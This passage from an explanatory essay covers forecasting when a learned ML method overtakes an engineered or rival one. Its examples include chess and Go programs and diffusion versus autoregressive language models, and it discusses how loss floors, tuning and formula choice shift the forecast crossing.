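| 0.20 | 10 billion | 50 | 16 |

If the true slope is 0.25 instead of 0.30, the crossing takes 46 times as much compute but comes only eight years later, because compute grows exponentially. If the slope is 0.35, the crossing comes five years earlier, and if it is 0.20, the wait doubles. At a slope of 0.10, the curves are parallel and never cross. The growth rate of compute matters as much as the slopes, and it depends on how much people decide to spend.

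### Floors, revisions and new methods

Missing a floor can throw off the forecast more than getting a slope wrong. If the learned method has an unnoticed floor of 0.1 and the engineered method has none, the crossing moves from 100,000 units to about 1.4 million, or from 25 years to 31 at the slower growth rate. The engineered method also retakes the lead at about 2.4 billion units. With a floor of 0.13, the learned method never gets ahead. Yet at 1,000 units that floor raises its error only from 1.26 to 1.39, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise or a slightly shallower slope.

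The procedure also assumes that both methods stay the same. At the slower growth rate, the ratio of the learned method's error to the engineered one's shrinks by 8.8 per cent a year. If engineers revise their method and cut its error by a further 3 per cent a year, the crossing comes after 37 years instead of 25. If they cut it by 9 per cent a year, the crossing never comes. If improvements to the learned method were equivalent to a further doubling of compute each year, close to what Thompson and colleagues estimated for image classifiers, the crossing would come in less than eight years.

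### Deep Blue and a hundred years of Go

Deep Blue's designers had a simpler problem. They needed only one curve, because they wanted their program to overtake one person, whose rating they could treat as roughly fixed. They also controlled the compute, so they didn't have to wait for faster computers to arrive. They assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, and used this to work out how fast a machine to build.

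Their figure would have given somewhat late dates for chess programs in general. At the growth in computing power that Thompson and colleagues measured, it implies a gain of 28 rating points a year, but ratings rose by 37.6. A forecaster would have expected a program 400 points behind its target to need 14 years, while on the actual trend it would have needed 11. This error is small for this kind of forecast. The trend was a good guide partly because chess programs kept much the same basic design over those decades, with search and a handwritten evaluation.

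In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

Hut's figure seems more reasonable if we assume that Go programs would have had to search as chess programs did. After one move by each side, there are about 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, or 325 times as many. If that ratio held throughout the game, looking 12 plies ahead would involve about 10^15 times as many positions in Go. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, computers would need 75 years to make up the difference. This is a reconstruction, since the quotation doesn't include Hut's reasoning, and the calculation ignores the ways in which programs skip unpromising moves.

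Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. If compute grows tenfold every five years, it increases by that factor in a little over 19 years, so someone who knew the figure in 1997 could have forecast the right year. The growth in compute was predictable, but nobody could have known how much Go would require, because AlphaGo depended on deep neural networks and on Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted only in 2006.

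Later forecasts have missed in both directions. An extrapolation of past gains on ImageNet predicted 5 per cent error by 2025, which was too early. In 2021, weather researchers wrote that replacing numerical models would take several breakthroughs. They gave no date, but the wait was shorter than they expected.

### A formula for a crossing between language models

A more explicit forecast concerns two kinds of language model. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, learns to predict each word piece from those before it. A masked diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden word pieces, using the text on both sides. Both are learned methods, but the diffusion model has less structure because it doesn't assume a left-to-right order.

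Diffusion models need much more compute to match autoregressive ones when each passage of text appears only once in training. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the case where text is scarce and models must train on it repeatedly. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens for up to 800 passes.

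Trained on 100 million word pieces with the compute that is best for a single pass, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65, while the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and further passes made such models worse as they memorized the text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, the most the researchers tried at that size, and showed no sign of getting worse.

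They then fitted a loss formula to each kind of model and solved for the compute at which the two losses are equal:

C* ∝ U^2.174

where U is the amount of distinct text. Doubling the text multiplies the compute at the crossing by 4.5, and ten times the text multiplies it by about 150. At a tenfold increase in compute every five years, ten times the text would delay the crossing by 11 years. More data therefore favours the method with more structure here, because an autoregressive model with plenty of text doesn't have to repeat any of it.

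With the published coefficients, the formula gives a crossing at about 4.7 × 10^19 operations for 100 million word pieces and 1.6 × 10^21 for 500 million. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it to set the compute budget for training a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model on 500 million word pieces, five times as much text as they had used to fit the formula. They ran out of compute after 130 passes over the text. At the usual six operations per parameter per word piece, the run had used about 9 × 10^20 operations, a little over half the predicted amount. The diffusion model still beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks.

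The test supports the forecast that diffusion would take the lead at about this scale, but it doesn't locate the crossing, because it compared benchmark scores at the end of training and the formula describes loss. The formula for repeated text also explained 98 per cent of the variance in the diffusion models' losses but only 76 per cent in the autoregressive models', and the crossing depends equally on both curves.

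In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal and identified several factors that change when it happens. They trained models with a billion parameters on a total of 96 billion word pieces, varying the number of distinct pieces from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. The diffusion model took the lead during training when there was the least distinct text. With more distinct text, the crossing came later or did not happen before the run ended. It also came slightly later with better text and earlier with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters. A formula that includes only the amount of text can't account for the effect of its quality.

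The date also depended on the test. Ni and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion word pieces, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model went ahead early in training on one pair of programming benchmarks, but only near the end on another pair. Ni and colleagues suspect this is because the first pair includes three worked examples with each question and the second includes none.

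### How better training moved that crossing

Both studies compared the models at a weight decay of 0.1, a common value. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, which discourages memorization. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with 100 million word pieces and much stronger weight decay. The table shows the losses of their models with 257 million parameters.

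| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With weight decay at 0.1, Xu and colleagues reproduced the diffusion model's lead. With stronger weight decay, the two models performed about equally, as they did at two other sizes. The figure for diffusion is an upper limit on the model's true loss, so the last row doesn't show that it was worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the autoregressive models had fallen behind largely because their training did too little to prevent memorization. They tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for the autoregressive model, but for the diffusion model they reused that weight decay and left the other settings unchanged. Further tuning of the diffusion model might therefore restore some of its lead.

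Prabhudesai and colleagues had looked for such an explanation. They tried hiding parts of the autoregressive model's input and randomly switching off some of its attention, and neither improved its loss. Training it on 16 different word orders brought it close to the diffusion model. But they left the weight decay at 0.1 throughout.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) shows why a fixed setting is misleading in this kind of comparison. Strong weight decay makes a model worse when text is abundant, and is best only when text is scarce and there is enough compute to go through it many times. According to the paper's fitted law, a weight decay of 1.0 becomes best at 1.1 × 10^18 operations with 100 million word pieces, and at 1.4 × 10^19 with 400 million. Prabhudesai and colleagues forecast the crossing for 100 million word pieces at about 40 times the compute at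 which the law favors that setting. The two studies trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the diffusion model overtook a rival whose settings had stopped suiting its compute budget well before the crossing.

The curve for autoregressive models also moved quickly. Two months after the diffusion forecast, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reported that autoregressive models with better regularization (measures against memorization) kept improving as they grew, even with a fixed amount of text. A combination of several such models, extrapolated to unlimited compute, matched the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. A month later, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributed most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly hiding word pieces, and found that autoregressive models with dropout and weight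 decay could match or beat it.

Random hiding does seem to help on its own. When Xu and colleagues added it to a strongly regularized autoregressive model, the gain was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. This lowers the autoregressive curve again, through the same idea that had made its competitor attractive.

### Choosing between methods from small runs

Choosing between candidate methods involves the same kind of forecast as dating a crossover, and researchers do it far more often. Yan and colleagues used their LCDB 1.1 database to test successive halving, a shortcut that drops the weakest candidates after each round of small trials. When the candidates' curves rarely crossed, it almost always picked the best or second-best candidate, but when they crossed often, it could do worse than choosing at random.

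Yan and colleagues point to earlier studies in which fitting a curve to each candidate's early results and extending it often failed to beat the simpler rule of picking the method with the best latest result. In their own database, a power law with a floor fitted poorly to curves that rose at some point instead of falling throughout. Its typical squared error on these curves was more than ten times as large as on the others, even on the points used for the fit.

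Early selection can work very well on closely related candidates. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (Wistuba and Pedapati, 2020) tracked the accuracy of 200 image-classification networks during training for each of five datasets. Training all of them fully took between 1,021 and 1,485 GPU hours per dataset. Successive halving took 54 to 88 hours and chose a network at most 0.62 percentage points less accurate than the best. The paper's own method, which also learned from curves on other datasets, was even faster in every case.

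All 200 networks came from one family of designs and had the same training schedule, so we would expect similarly shaped curves. A learned method and an engineered one have much less in common. Each network's curve also tracked a single training run, whereas the curves in LCDB 1.1 compare separate runs on different amounts of data. Successive halving is therefore safest for choosing among variants of one method, and riskiest for deciding whether to abandon a learned method that is still behind.

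### How far fitted curves have held

Recent tests show that fitted curves can predict results somewhat beyond the data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* describes a network that grows during training and has a steeper slope than the standard design. A run with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit had a slightly lower loss than predicted. Under the fitted laws, the new design's compute-equivalent gain is 1.6 at the end of the measured range and 2.7 at 10^25 operations, the scale of a large modern training run. The 2.7 figure also depends on extrapolating the standard design's curve and assuming that both designs have the same loss floor.

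*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute, with an average error of less than three percentage points. The fit left out every run that scored within five points of guessing, because those results were too noisy. A fit like this would therefore exclude results from a learned method that has barely begun to work, although a forecast of when it will overtake the engineered method would be most valuable at that stage.

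An eightfold increase in compute takes about four and a half years if compute grows tenfold every five years, or a year and a half if it grows 4.1-fold a year. In the worked example, a team whose largest experiments used 1,000 units of compute would have to extrapolate its curves to 100 times that amount to reach the crossing.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the distance of the extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) used low-compute runs to predict 112 high-compute ones. For models with a near-optimal balance of size and data, the formula popularized by Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds separate terms for the two, was wrong by 3.47 per cent on average. A formula that links the terms was wrong by 0.88 per cent. If an error of this kind affects one of two curves whose slopes differ by 0.02 and whose floors are both zero, 3.47 per cent moves the crossing by a factor of 5.5, and 0.88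 per cent moves it by a factor of 1.5. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, for repeated text, their own linked formula predicted better than the type Prabhudesai and colleagues had used for the diffusion forecast.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for extrapolation methods, also reports failures that more data wouldn't fix. A standard way of fitting the formula with separate terms did badly on models that learn from both images and text, because its rule for estimating compute didn't suit those models.

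Small experiments can also mislead because they are poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they found no regular curve. With 64 they found a curve that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they found one that extrapolated accurately. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. As in Sennrich and Zhang's translation experiment, too little tuning can therefore make a learned method's curve look too steep, which makes the forecast crossing too early.

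Even with thorough tuning, estimates of the floor varied widely between independent sets of 128 runs. Lourie and colleagues point out that when two curves are extended far enough, the comparison depends almost entirely on their estimated floors. They illustrate how this can affect a forecast by comparing two versions of the transformer. One places the layers that steady the network's signals before each main processing step, and the other places them after. Developers took nearly three years to settle on placing them before.

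Lourie and colleagues fitted both versions at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the fits at 134 million. Placing the layers before was better throughout that range. When each version had its own floor, the fitted curves crossed at a larger scale, and the other version eventually did better. When the two shared a floor, the curves never crossed. Both pairs of curves predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the largest runs did not favor either forecast.
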